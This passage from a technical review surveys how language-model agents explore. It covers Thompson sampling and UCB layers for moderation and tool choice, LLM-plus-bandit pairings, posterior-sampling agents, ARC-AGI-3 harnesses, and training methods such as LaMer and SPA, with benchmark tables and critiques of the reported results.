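Thompson sampling's behavior depends on how much evidence is behind the 0.6. Suppose the posterior is Beta(3,2), a very wide distribution with a mean of 0.6. A random draw is above 2/3 in 41% of cases, so the system publishes that share of these posts. If the first one is harmless, the share rises to 54%, and if it is hateful, the share falls to 21%. If the 0.6 comes from about 500 reviewed posts instead, the system publishes only about one post in a thousand.

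The system estimates that publishing one of these posts scores 0.1 points lower on average than blocking it, while correcting the mistake adds 0.35 points on every later post of this kind. A few trials are clearly worthwhile if the slang is going to last.

#### A test that is hard on greedy policies

Li et al. and Felicioni et al. both used a public collection of about 136,000 comments, of which 36% count as hateful. The other 64% are harmless, just below the 2/3 needed to make publishing worthwhile. A greedy model that has learned only this average will block every comment and learn nothing more about which ones are harmless.

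Always blocking earns 0.5 points per comment, always publishing earns 0.46, and perfect decisions would earn 0.82. Always publishing earns more than always blocking only when over 2/3 of comments are harmless. Two of the other three datasets in the Felicioni test are also below that threshold (50% and 58%), and the third is almost exactly at it (66.9%). Exploring would probably have a smaller advantage on a platform where 95% of posts are harmless, since a greedy policy would start by publishing and get its mistakes corrected.

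#### Results for both versions

Li and colleagues tested GPT-HyperAgent with GPT-2 and with Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. With the pretrained model frozen, GPT-HyperAgent had lower regret than a greedy policy and an ordinary ensemble of last layers. GPT-2's features worked better than Pythia-14M's, and fine-tuning the pretrained model lowered regret further. Li and colleagues also report that the method cut labelling effort tenfold compared with the greedy policy, whose accuracy varied widely between runs.

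Ensemble++ had similar results on the same task. It was more accurate than the greedy policy and the ordinary ensemble, and its results varied less between runs. Fine-tuning again helped.

They also claim that Ensemble++ needed about 80% fewer human reviews than a greedy policy after 10,000 posts, but no figure in the paper shows this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the task. Reviewers label only the published posts, and 64% of all posts are harmless, so a policy that publishes every harmless post sends at least 64% of posts to review. Even compared with a greedy policy that published everything, that is a reduction of at most 36%. Either the 80% is based on a different way of counting reviews, or Ensemble++ blocked a large share of the harmless posts.

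Li et al. did not compare Ensemble++ with epinets in the language test because the usual epinet design needs the raw input, which is awkward with text. But the comparison was possible, since Osband et al. and Felicioni et al. had both built epinets that use only the language model's features. Li et al. also did not test last-layer Laplace on this task, although it had done best in the earlier study. With GPT-2 frozen, exact Thompson sampling on the last layer would have been an equally natural comparison. The language results therefore show that using an uncertainty estimate is better than using none, but not that Ensemble++ is the best way to get one.

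### A newer test with tools

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2026. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) added an uncertainty layer to two models somewhat larger than GPT-2, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on a more current kind of task. The models had to pick the right software tools for a stream of requests, some of which could need several tools, and they reasoned in writing before each choice.

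OLIVIA freezes the language model and takes its features just before it names a tool. Each tool *a* has its own *μₐ* and Σₐ, with the exact linear update. OLIVIA uses UCB instead of Thompson sampling, so it picks the tool with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_a=\mu_a^{\top}x+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma_a\,x}$$

The second term is the exploration bonus, and *α* sets its size. OLIVIA initializes *μₐ* to the language model's representation of the tool's name, so a tool called "weather forecast" starts with an advantage on questions about rain.

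Yu and colleagues compared it with a fixed version of the same model and with CLIN, which writes lessons into a text memory after each request. The scores are F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that the system chose. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, CLIN | Qwen3-4B, OLIVIA | Mistral-7B, fixed | Mistral-7B, CLIN | Mistral-7B, OLIVIA |
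|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA beat the fixed model in all eight comparisons and beat CLIN in seven. The gains were mostly modest, and every method scored poorly on two benchmarks. A plain bandit algorithm did worse than the fixed model every time. Its scores were identical for Qwen and Mistral, so it apparently did not use their features, which suggests that the pretrained model provides much of the benefit.

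Exact updates take little time here, but they need a lot of memory when there are many tools. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 features, so each Σₐ has about 6.6 million entries. A hundred tools would need 655 million, about a sixth of the language model's parameter count. An approximation like Ensemble++, with eight trained columns, eight fixed ones and a set of average weights, would need only about 44,000 numbers per tool. It could be useful even with a frozen model, but it would save memory by using few columns, a case the theorem does not cover.

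The results don't show how much exploring itself helped. The fixed model got no feedback, so some of OLIVIA's lead must come from learning which tools were right. Yu and colleagues report that a moderate exploration bonus worked better than a very small one, which is some evidence that exploring helped.

OLIVIA also received unusually good feedback, because an answer key showed after every choice whether that tool belonged to the correct set. In practice, a user may complain about the final answer without saying which of five tool calls was wrong. In simulations with artificial data, the layer chose the best action 98% of the time with feedback on every step, but only 36% of the time when the feedback came at the end.

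## Pairing the model with an exploration algorithm

A learned last layer needs the model's internal features, but companies that sell access to the strongest models usually return only text. Developers without those features can still build an explicit procedure around the model. The model supplies knowledge and hypotheses, and the procedure selects what to try or at least checks the model's choices.

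It matters whether the model or the algorithm makes the final choice. In the chemistry study, the models had a statistical tool that could account for uncertainty, but they made the final choice themselves and stayed close to past experiments. A developer can give the model a much smaller role, for example by having it write one list of options and leaving every later choice to a bandit algorithm. The model can also have a much larger role, up to writing a program that simulates its surroundings.

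### A short list from the model

A bandit algorithm has to try every arm, so it fails when there are more arms than rounds. A service with 1,682 films and 1,000 rounds can't show each film even once. Someone who knew about films could rule out most of them before the first round, and a language model might be able to do the same.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation and exploration separately. To test exploitation, they gave the model a finished record and asked only for the best action. In the simplest version, the model had to name which of five arms had the highest average reward. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes as the record got longer and the averages got closer, so some of GPT-4's trouble with raw histories in the 2024 bandit tests probably came from bad arithmetic.

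Contextual problems were harder. Each round showed some numbers on a screen, and each button's average reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, though the prompt didn't mention this. GPT-4 was nearly perfect with one number, two buttons and 50 past rounds, but with two numbers, even GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to the data.

A record of 4,000 rounds did not fit into GPT-4's prompt. Harris and Slivkins shortened it by keeping only the rounds most similar to the present one, by averaging groups of similar rounds, or both. GPT-4 then picked the right button 80% to 90% of the time when it answered immediately, and 60% to 85% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. But with five numbers and five buttons, GPT-4o picked the right button only about 60% of the time even with the best of these summaries, much less often than linear regression did.

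Linear regression has an advantage when the rewards are weighted sums, so the researchers also tried a task where the rewards are not. In this task, the model reads a description of a room and chooses an action, such as eating the food or leaving. Linear regression was right only 70% of the time but still beat every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o that they tested.

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-5.2 on the small number task when it could write and run Python code. But the experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code. Linear regression on a few thousand records takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a language model for this part of the job.

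The models were much more useful for exploration. In the film task, Qwen-2.5 or Mistral-7B chose 10 or 19 titles from the full list, and UCB1 then chose among those titles for 1,000 rounds. The rewards came from the ratings of 943 real users, with the missing ratings filled in statistically. The table shows the average total out of a possible 1,000 points:

| Who chose the films | 10 films | 19 films |
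|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

These totals depend more on the average quality of the list than on its best film, because UCB1 explores so much. With ten arms, one of them better than the rest by 0.2, it would play the best arm in only about 30% of 1,000 rounds. A list of films that most people like would therefore score well even if it missed a particular user's favourite.

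In another task, GPT-4o proposed titles for research papers after reading their abstracts, and a title's reward depended on how close its meaning was to that of the real title. Across six areas of physics, the average reward was 0.70 with one proposal and 0.74 with five. Choosing five existing titles by their similarity to the abstract gave about 0.42. Exploring added little in this task because the model's first guess was good.

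The weakness of this arrangement is that the algorithm can never choose something the model left out. If *μ** is the average reward of the best action overall and *μ* with subscript *L* is that of the best action on the list, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=T(\mu^*-\mu_L)+\text{regret within the list}$$

With a gap of 0.05, the algorithm loses 50 points over 1,000 rounds and 500 over 10,000, however well it explores. A longer list usually makes the gap smaller but gives the algorithm more arms to test. It might help to show the model the results after a while and ask for more candidates like the best ones. Harris and Slivkins suggest something similar for future work.

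### The model as the parts of an algorithm

When actions have lasting effects, the learner has to plan ahead as well as compare its options. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* extends Thompson sampling to this case. The learner draws one complete version of the environment that fits the evidence so far, works out the best behaviour in that version, and follows it for a whole attempt at the task before updating its beliefs. If it drew a new version at every step, it might set off towards a distant reward and turn back halfway.

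Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over environments described in ordinary language. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) replace it with a text that records what the learner knows and how sure it is. Each attempt then goes as follows:

1. One call to the model reads the text and writes a plausible version of the environment.
2. A separate call for each action chooses what would be best if that version were true.
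3. After the attempt, a final call reads what happened and rewrites the text.

None of the prompts tells the model to explore.

One of their tasks is a lock with a code of three different digits. After each digit, the learner finds out whether it is in the right place, elsewhere in the code, or not in the code. Suppose the first call proposes 4-7-1, and the feedback is that 4 belongs elsewhere, 7 is not in the code and 1 is in the right place. The code must then end in 4-1, and the first digit can be anything except 1, 4 or 7, so one attempt has reduced the possible codes from 720 to seven.

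#### Results

On the lock and on a version of the word game Wordle, posterior sampling had lower regret than the three other agent designs tested. One of these, Reflexion, has the model write advice to itself after each attempt. Early on, its advice was mostly to try untested digits, with no strategy for doing so. Another design shows the model its past attempts, and the third has it simulate the results of each action. Switching the best of these three designs from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did not make it significantly better at Wordle than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

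They also tested the method on the five-arm bandit problem from the 2024 tests. At a sampling temperature of 1.2, it had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. This is weak evidence, because there were only 20 runs and short tests favour players that explore too little. At temperatures of 1 and below, the model often wrote a version of the problem in which the arm with the most successes so far was best, so its choices were close to greedy. In a problem this simple, an ordinary random number generator could make the draw exactly.

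In a customer service task, the learner had 20 turns to find out what was wrong with a customer's product. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes, which sometimes left out the true one. The method cannot recover a cause that is missing from this list, and it did not clearly beat the other designs. It did far better when the researchers told GPT-4o to include the true cause, but nobody could do that in real use.

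#### Where it breaks down

The hardest test was a river with three positions. Swimming downstream always works and leads to a reward of 0.005. Swimming upstream works only 35% of the time, but the far end gives a reward of 1. With GPT-4o, the method's regret grew almost linearly. With the reasoning model o1-mini, the method matched an exact version of the algorithm, but it failed when the river had a fourth position.

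They found several causes. The text still had some probability on moves that never happen. The model also chose bad actions even when given an accurate description of the river, because it undervalued a long swim towards a large reward. With GPT-4o, an update occasionally dropped a fact from the text, and learning stopped if that fact was needed to reach the far end.

Another weakness is that Thompson sampling itself only takes actions that could be part of the best behaviour. In the lock example, every attempt would end in 4-1 and test one new first digit, so opening the lock could take seven more attempts. Entering 2-3-5 can't open the lock, but it tests three digits at once. With that approach, the learner needs at most three more attempts.

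Arumugam and Griffiths built a second agent that makes this kind of trade-off. For each available action, one model call estimates the expected regret and another estimates how much the learner would find out, and a small program balances the two. This agent opened the lock faster. It also solved a problem with ten ordinary arms and one extra arm. One ordinary arm always gives a reward of 1 point and the rest give nothing, while the extra arm gives a small reward that reveals which arm is best. Thompson sampling never plays the extra arm, so it tries an average of 4.5 wrong arms first and loses a point on each. Playing the extra arm once loses about 0.85 points on average.

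### A program and a record of what is untested

In video games without instructions, the learner doesn't know what the objects are. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) have the model write a Python program that simulates the game. Their system turns each screen into a list of objects and checks the program against every move so far. If the program gets any of them wrong, the model repairs it. Once the program fits, the system can search it for a route to the suspected goal. If the route fails in the real game, the model uses that failure as evidence for the next repair.

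A program can fit every past move and still leave out something the player has never touched. OPINE-World therefore counts what has happened each time an action affected each type of object. If the player has seen the effect of an action on an object type *n* times, and the most common effect occurred *s* times, the system draws a random number from Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) and subtracts it from 1 to get a priority. Here are three invented examples:

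| Object and action | Times tried | Most common effect | Average priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a lever | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| Click a red tile | 9 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Click a door | 9 | 9 | 0.09 |

Because the priorities are random draws, the lever ranks above the door 91% of the time but above the red tile only 55% of the time.

The red tile's mixed results have a different meaning from the lever's lack of results. Suppose that five clicks turned a tile blue and four did nothing. The games are deterministic, so some condition must separate the two groups. The system looks for one and then scores each group separately:

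$$\text{priority}=1-\frac{s}{n+1}$$

All nine clicks together would score 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. If the five tiles that changed were all next to a wall and the other four were not, the two groups score 1 − 5/6 and 1 − 4/5, or about 0.17 and 0.20. The player can now treat red tiles as understood and click the lever.

This reasoning would fail in a game with real randomness. If a click worked half the time by chance, the score would still be about 0.5 after a thousand clicks, because the formula counts aleatoric uncertainty as something left to learn. Courtis and colleagues accept this limit and say that random environments would need a different design. The score also doesn't measure whether an object matters for winning, and in one game the system used actions to investigate an uncertainty that was irrelevant to the goal.

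#### Results on ARC-AGI-3

Courtis and colleagues ran the system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which have 183 levels:

| Version | Score | Games finished | Levels finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full system | 84.3% | 21 | 176 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, full system | 78.4% | 20 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no uncertainty record | 58.2% | 12 | 126 |

They report that without the system, GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. These baselines make the system's gains look too large, because the bare models could not run code or keep files. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on the same public games in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool, and it scored 45.4%. Basic tools could therefore account for most of the rise from 1.5% to 78.4%.

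The 20-point drop after removing the uncertainty record is better evidence, because the model, the games and the limit on actions stayed the same. In nine games where the two versions finished different numbers of levels, the full system encountered 920 distinct effects and the reduced version 449, mostly because the full system finished more levels. Both encountered around 16 effects per finished level. Repeats made up 14.4% of the reduced version's action sequences, compared with 6.0% of the full system's. In one game, the reduced version kept rearranging the same pieces without finding the interaction it needed.

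Better exploration accounts for only part of the 20 points, because the record also helps the model write the program. When different versions received the same 757 moves from one game, programs written with the record predicted 84% of unseen moves correctly, compared with 72% without it. Each version was run only five times, and the results varied a lot.

Random exploration did not make up for removing the record. When Courtis and colleagues removed the record and sent the player to a random object 10% of the time, the system scored 39.5% after 400 actions per game. It scored 53.0% with neither the record nor random exploration, and the full system scored 66.0%.

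### Checking the model's predictions

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, also has the model write a program that simulates its surroundings, but it lets the model decide what to try next instead of using a formula. The harness replays the whole history through the program, uses it to search for plans, and carries out each plan one step at a time. If a result differs from the program's prediction, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

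For example, in one of its games, the player has to discover which strings of letters the game accepts. The game accepted "a", so GPT-6 Astra guessed that strings had to end in *a*. When the game rejected "ba", the model changed the rule to strings that start and end in *a*. The game then accepted "ac", which ruled that out too. Astra next guessed that a string needs more *a*'s than *b*'s. It tested this on "baa", "abba" and "cad", and all three results fit the rule. It then classified all eight strings in the quiz correctly.

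Unlike the team's July result on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the newer paper's scores are separate for each model:

| Model | Ordinary coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

Zeng and colleagues tested the harness with Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games, removing one part at a time. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the search for plans lowered it to 59.2%. The score fell most, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped after a wrong prediction. In one such run, the model planned 43 moves, assuming it could reuse a refuelling station. The first move showed that the station had disappeared, but the harness carried out the other 42 and the player ran out of energy.

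Schema and OPINE-World both used Opus 4.8, and Schema scored higher even though it keeps no counts. A good harness can evidently do well on these games without an explicit record of uncertainty. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so counts might still help Schema.

### Do stronger models still need this?

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with only better memory, which suggests that a strong enough model can do the procedure's job itself. Some of the evidence on Schema points the same way. DiG-bench, the collection that includes the string game, has 21 public games with hidden rules. These are the average numbers of games that Astra won over three runs:

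| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema's lead shrank from almost eleven games to about two when Astra reasoned more. But Astra did slightly better at medium effort with Schema than at maximum effort without it, so the harness can replace a lot of reasoning. The lead was still large on the hardest games. Over all effort levels and runs, Astra won 17 of 27 attempts with Schema and 5 without it.

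Schema also seems to help in very long tasks. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms and 100 gems, Astra had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions with Schema, compared with 23 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, at a similar cost. Each setup was run only once, so some of that lead could be luck.

Astra's 99.9% and OPINE-World's 84.3% are not directly comparable, because Astra's score comes from a newer model on private games and OPINE-World's comes from GPT-5.5 on public ones. A fair test would change only the exploration procedure and keep the same model, reasoning effort, games, memory, and limits on actions and spending.

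The spending limit alone can reverse a ranking. With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World cost $17,334 for the 25 games. NOOA, an agent system from NVIDIA, reported 50.2% with the same model for $446. After two hours of running time, NOOA was ahead by 50.2% to 38.9%, and OPINE-World overtook it only later. (Courtis and colleagues could not check NOOA's cost figure.)

Astra has almost no room to improve on ARC-AGI-3, so the test should use tasks where it still fails. RoboQuest's simulated kitchen would be a good choice, because the robot often left drawers and boxes unopened. A record like OPINE-World's would keep those untried actions a high priority, though it would need an extra rule for experiments that do damage.

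### Model calls per decision

These pairings differ greatly in how often they call the language model. Posterior sampling makes *H* + 2 calls in an attempt with *H* actions.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Calls per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, then UCB1 | 1 for 1,000 rounds | 0.001 |
| Posterior sampling, bandit problem | 3 per round | 3 |
| Posterior sampling, three-digit lock | 5 per attempt | 1.7 |
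| Weighing regret against information, lock | 2 for each of 10 digits, plus updates | More than 20 |
| Schema | None while predictions hold | Varies |

By comparison, a learned last layer takes one run of the model per decision, and the model can be small.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because some calls are far longer than others. At GPT-4o's prices, posterior sampling cost about one cent per decision in the bandit problem and half a cent on the lock. OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 cost $693 per game for at most 2,000 actions, or at least 35 cents per action. Most of that pays for writing and repairing the program, which is worth more the longer the rules stay the same. In MazeBench, Schema learned how sliding on ice works, and about 25,000 actions later it used the code it had written for this to plan a 38-move route through a new room. Every prediction was right, so the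 harness carried out all 38 moves without calling the model again.

A learned last layer is better suited to a platform that moderates millions of posts, because even one cent per decision is expensive at that volume and a short list doesn't help when the only actions are to publish or block. A laboratory, by contrast, can afford to have the model weigh every option before each trial, because a single experiment can easily cost more than hundreds of model calls.

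## Training a model to explore

An exploration algorithm or a harness adds work to every decision. Training could move that work to before deployment by changing the model's weights so that it explores without outside help. Schmied and colleagues showed that this can work for small Gemma models on bandit problems. Training a model to also explore in situations unlike its training tasks is harder.

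The methods differ in what the developer must supply. Some need an expert for the model to imitate, either an algorithm or a stronger model. Others need a large collection of scored tasks, a simulator that can restart a failed task, or a list of everything there is to discover.

### Imitating a good explorer

In bandit problems, the expert can be UCB. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) recorded UCB's play and fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the record so far. UCB tries everything early and narrows its choices later, so a model that learns to predict those choices should learn to do the same.

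The idea came from smaller, specialised networks. Laskin and colleagues introduced *algorithm distillation* in 2022, training a network on the learning histories of reinforcement learning algorithms until it could imitate the learning process on new problems. Lee and colleagues trained a *decision-pretrained transformer* to predict the best action from a record of results, which leads to Thompson sampling if the network then draws its action from the predicted probabilities. (The networks that generated missing outcomes also learned from past records, but they predicted results and left the choice to a fixed rule.)

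Nie and colleagues tested their models on 16 plain bandit problems and two contextual ones. The plain problems had 5 or 20 arms, with large or small reward gaps between arms and either meaningless or descriptive arm names. In the contextual problems, the model read a description of a user and recommended one of 10 or 30 films. Each player's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other players in which it earned significantly more reward.

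| Player | Plain bandits | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw history | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Flash trained on UCB's choices, raw history | 65.6 | 28.6 |
| Flash trained on UCB's choices, with UCB's calculations in the prompt | 28.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best result without training or examples | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| UCB | 90.6 | 96.4 |

After training, the smaller Flash model did better than the larger Pro model. It scored 89.3 on films when the prompt listed each film's estimated reward and exploration bonus, so it only had to add the two numbers and pick the film with the largest sum. When it was given the raw history and had to work out its own uncertainty, it scored only 28.6.

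Imitation can also produce a model that does well on average but sometimes fails badly. In *When Greedy Wins*, trained models performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in runs six times longer than those in training, but were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring early and fail. This may be because an expert's records contain little late exploration. If UCB picks the option that looks best so far in 95% of late rounds, a model that always picks that option matches UCB in 95% of those rounds without exploring in any of them.

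### Imitating a stronger model

Most tasks have no equivalent of UCB, so developers often start from human demonstrations. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for exploration in the expert records of WebShop, a simulated online shop. Only about one action in a thousand went to the next page, back a page or to the home page. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on these records never took such an action. Three methods of further training raised the share to 1% at most. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and this model hardly ever tried these actions.

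The SAFARI method replaces the human experts with GPT-4o as the teacher. The teacher keeps its history as a tree of the actions it has tried, with a note on each, so that it can abandon a bad branch or return to the best product so far. The student learns from the teacher's successful attempts, with a preference for short ones. In a second stage, the researchers take situations from the teacher's attempts and get a next action from both the teacher and the student. They play each option to the end several times and train the student towards the one with the higher average reward.

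The student's average reward in WebShop was 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier method, IPR. On tasks where IPR had scored below 0.5, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.45, while on tasks where IPR had scored a perfect 1, it fell to 0.89. Guan and colleagues conclude that exploration helps most on hard tasks and slightly reduces reward on easy ones.

That is plausible, but grouping the tasks by IPR's score exaggerates both effects. No method could have beaten IPR on tasks that IPR solved perfectly, and almost any other method would probably do better on tasks chosen because IPR did badly on them. A fairer test would define difficulty without using either method's score.

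The student also depends on its teacher. When it started from the ordinary demonstrations, it reached only 0.66 after the same second stage. Guan and colleagues note that the teacher's knowledge may limit what the student learns to explore.

### Learning from its own best attempts

A model that sometimes explores well can be trained on its own attempts. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten kinds of text task, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit problem. The model usually made 20 attempts at each task, at a high temperature to vary them. The researchers then paired the success that took the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse attempt and trained the model to prefer the better one.

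The average success rate over the ten kinds of task rose by 47% of its original value, with no noticeable loss on standard tests of other abilities. The model also needed fewer turns. Since the training favours quick successes, it doesn't reward questions whose answers don't help. But the method can't start on a task where all 20 attempts fail.

Choosing which tasks to practise is a bandit problem, and Tajwar and colleagues used UCB to solve it. The reward for choosing a group of tasks was the spread of the model's results divided by their average, because the model learns little when every attempt goes equally well. In the game twenty questions, this gave a success rate 1.4 percentage points higher than choosing tasks at random.

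### How ordinary reinforcement learning can narrow a model

Training on reward can make a model both more successful and less varied. Suppose a model can use two methods to solve puzzles. Method A solves 30% of the puzzles, method B solves a different 20%, and the model can't predict which method will work on a given puzzle. It picks A 60% of the time.

On a single try, the model succeeds 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 26% of the time. With eight independent tries at the same puzzle, it nearly always uses both methods at least once, so it solves about 50% of the puzzles. Training that rewards success on a single try will push it towards always using A. Always using A raises its single-try success rate to 30%, but lowers its success rate within eight tries to 30%.

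Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, observed this pattern and called it *exploration collapse*. One of their tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training | First try | Within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.0% |
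| The same, with coordinates in the prompt | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Learning to predict the game first, with coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Learning to predict the game first, without coordinates | 36.3% | 40.6% |

After ordinary training, seven extra tries added only 8 percentage points, so the model was mostly repeating itself. The collapse varied by game. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, success within eight tries fell for all four models in the study. In Sokoban, it fell clearly for only one of the four and rose for the two smallest. The measure is also indirect, because the eight tries share no information, and a model could show no variety simply because it always played the same correct solution.

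In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in WebShop, both success rates rose during training. Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from how familiar the text is to the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model seems to be choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity was 164 for a Sokoban board written as rows of symbols, even though each cell has only seven possible values. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets lowered it to about 20.

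Their remedy, SPA, teaches the model how the game works before rewarding it for winning. Before each move, the model describes the board and predicts how the board will look afterwards. The researchers replace these descriptions and predictions with the true boards, fine-tune the model on the corrected text, and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that has learned how the puzzle works can choose whichever of methods A and B above it needs, so it could solve 50% on the first try.

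First-try success in Sokoban rose from 25.6% to 59.8%, but coordinates alone account for 27 of those 34 points. In FrozenLake, coordinates raised success only from 22.1% to 27.6%, and learning to predict raised it to 70.9%. The method needs a simulator that reveals the true state. When the model trained on its own uncorrected descriptions, its Sokoban success was 39.2%, lower than with coordinates and no prediction training. All these numbers come from single training runs.

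### Giving credit across several attempts

SPA still rewards each attempt separately, so a failed attempt that reveals something useful gets no reward. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that changes what the reward covers. LaMer is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

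LaMer gives the model up to three attempts at each task, always from the same starting point. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, then reads both before it tries again. If *g₀*, *g₁* and *g₂* are the rewards from the three attempts, the return from the start of the first attempt is

$$G=g_0+\gamma g_1+\gamma^2 g_2$$

The discount *γ* is normally 0.6, so a success on the second attempt is worth 0.6 and a success on the third is worth 0.36. Each action gets credit for the rest of its own attempt and for later attempts. The reflection gets credit for the attempt that follows it, so the model also learns to write useful reflections.

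Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.3 on every attempt. Another explores on its first attempt, which always fails, and then succeeds with probability 0.9 on each later attempt. A success ends the task and is worth 1 point before discounting.

| Policy | Succeeds on first attempt | On second | On third | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to win | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.147 | 0.48 |
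| Looks around first | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Exploring first is better when the discount *γ* is 0.6, but if only the first attempt counts, it scores 0 and the other policy scores 0.3. The two policies are equal when *γ* is about 0.45. A developer can therefore use the discount to set how much early exploration is worth. In the experiments, 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 worked best for Minesweeper, where the player has to deduce the positions of hidden mines.

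#### What the model gained and lost

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and compared LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tested. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update of the weights. These are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Task and method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
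| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better by the third, consistent with the example. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for these two tasks when only one attempt is possible.

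Exploration probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A Sokoban player can see the entire board from the start and has nothing hidden to find, yet LaMer gained 13.5 points there between the first and third attempts. The model must have become better at learning from its mistakes, which it had not practiced in ordinary training.

In all three tasks, the model did better when it kept only its reflections in memory than when it also kept the full record. It solved 80.5% of Minesweeper tasks within three attempts with reflections alone, and 74.4% with both. This fits the chemistry study, in which a list of past experiments kept the models' choices close to what they had already tried.

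LaMer takes about twice as long to train as the ordinary method because its second attempt can't start until the first has failed, whereas ordinary attempts can all run at once.

### Rewarding discovery

A developer can also reward exploration directly. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put models in three text environments without a task and asked them to find out as much as possible within 100 steps. For each environment, a program extracted a list of *checkpoints* from the simulator: places to visit, objects to find and actions that work. The model's coverage is

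$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{checkpoints reached}}{\text{all checkpoints on the list}}$$

Each model wrote notes on what it had found, and an untrained Qwen3-4B read them before doing a task in the same environment. The last column shows how the notes changed Qwen3-4B's success rate, as a test of whether the exploration was useful.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in task success (points) |
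|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training the Qwen models to complete tasks lowered their coverage. Part of the drop may have come from the unusual request to explore without a task. In one example, the task-trained model declared itself done after a single step, perhaps because it had always been given a task in training. But it also behaved narrowly during ordinary tasks. In failed attempts, 63% of its actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error.

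Notes from poor explorers did more harm than good. Even a model trained to explore wrote harmful notes when it had only ten steps, evidently because a few hasty observations can mislead the reader.

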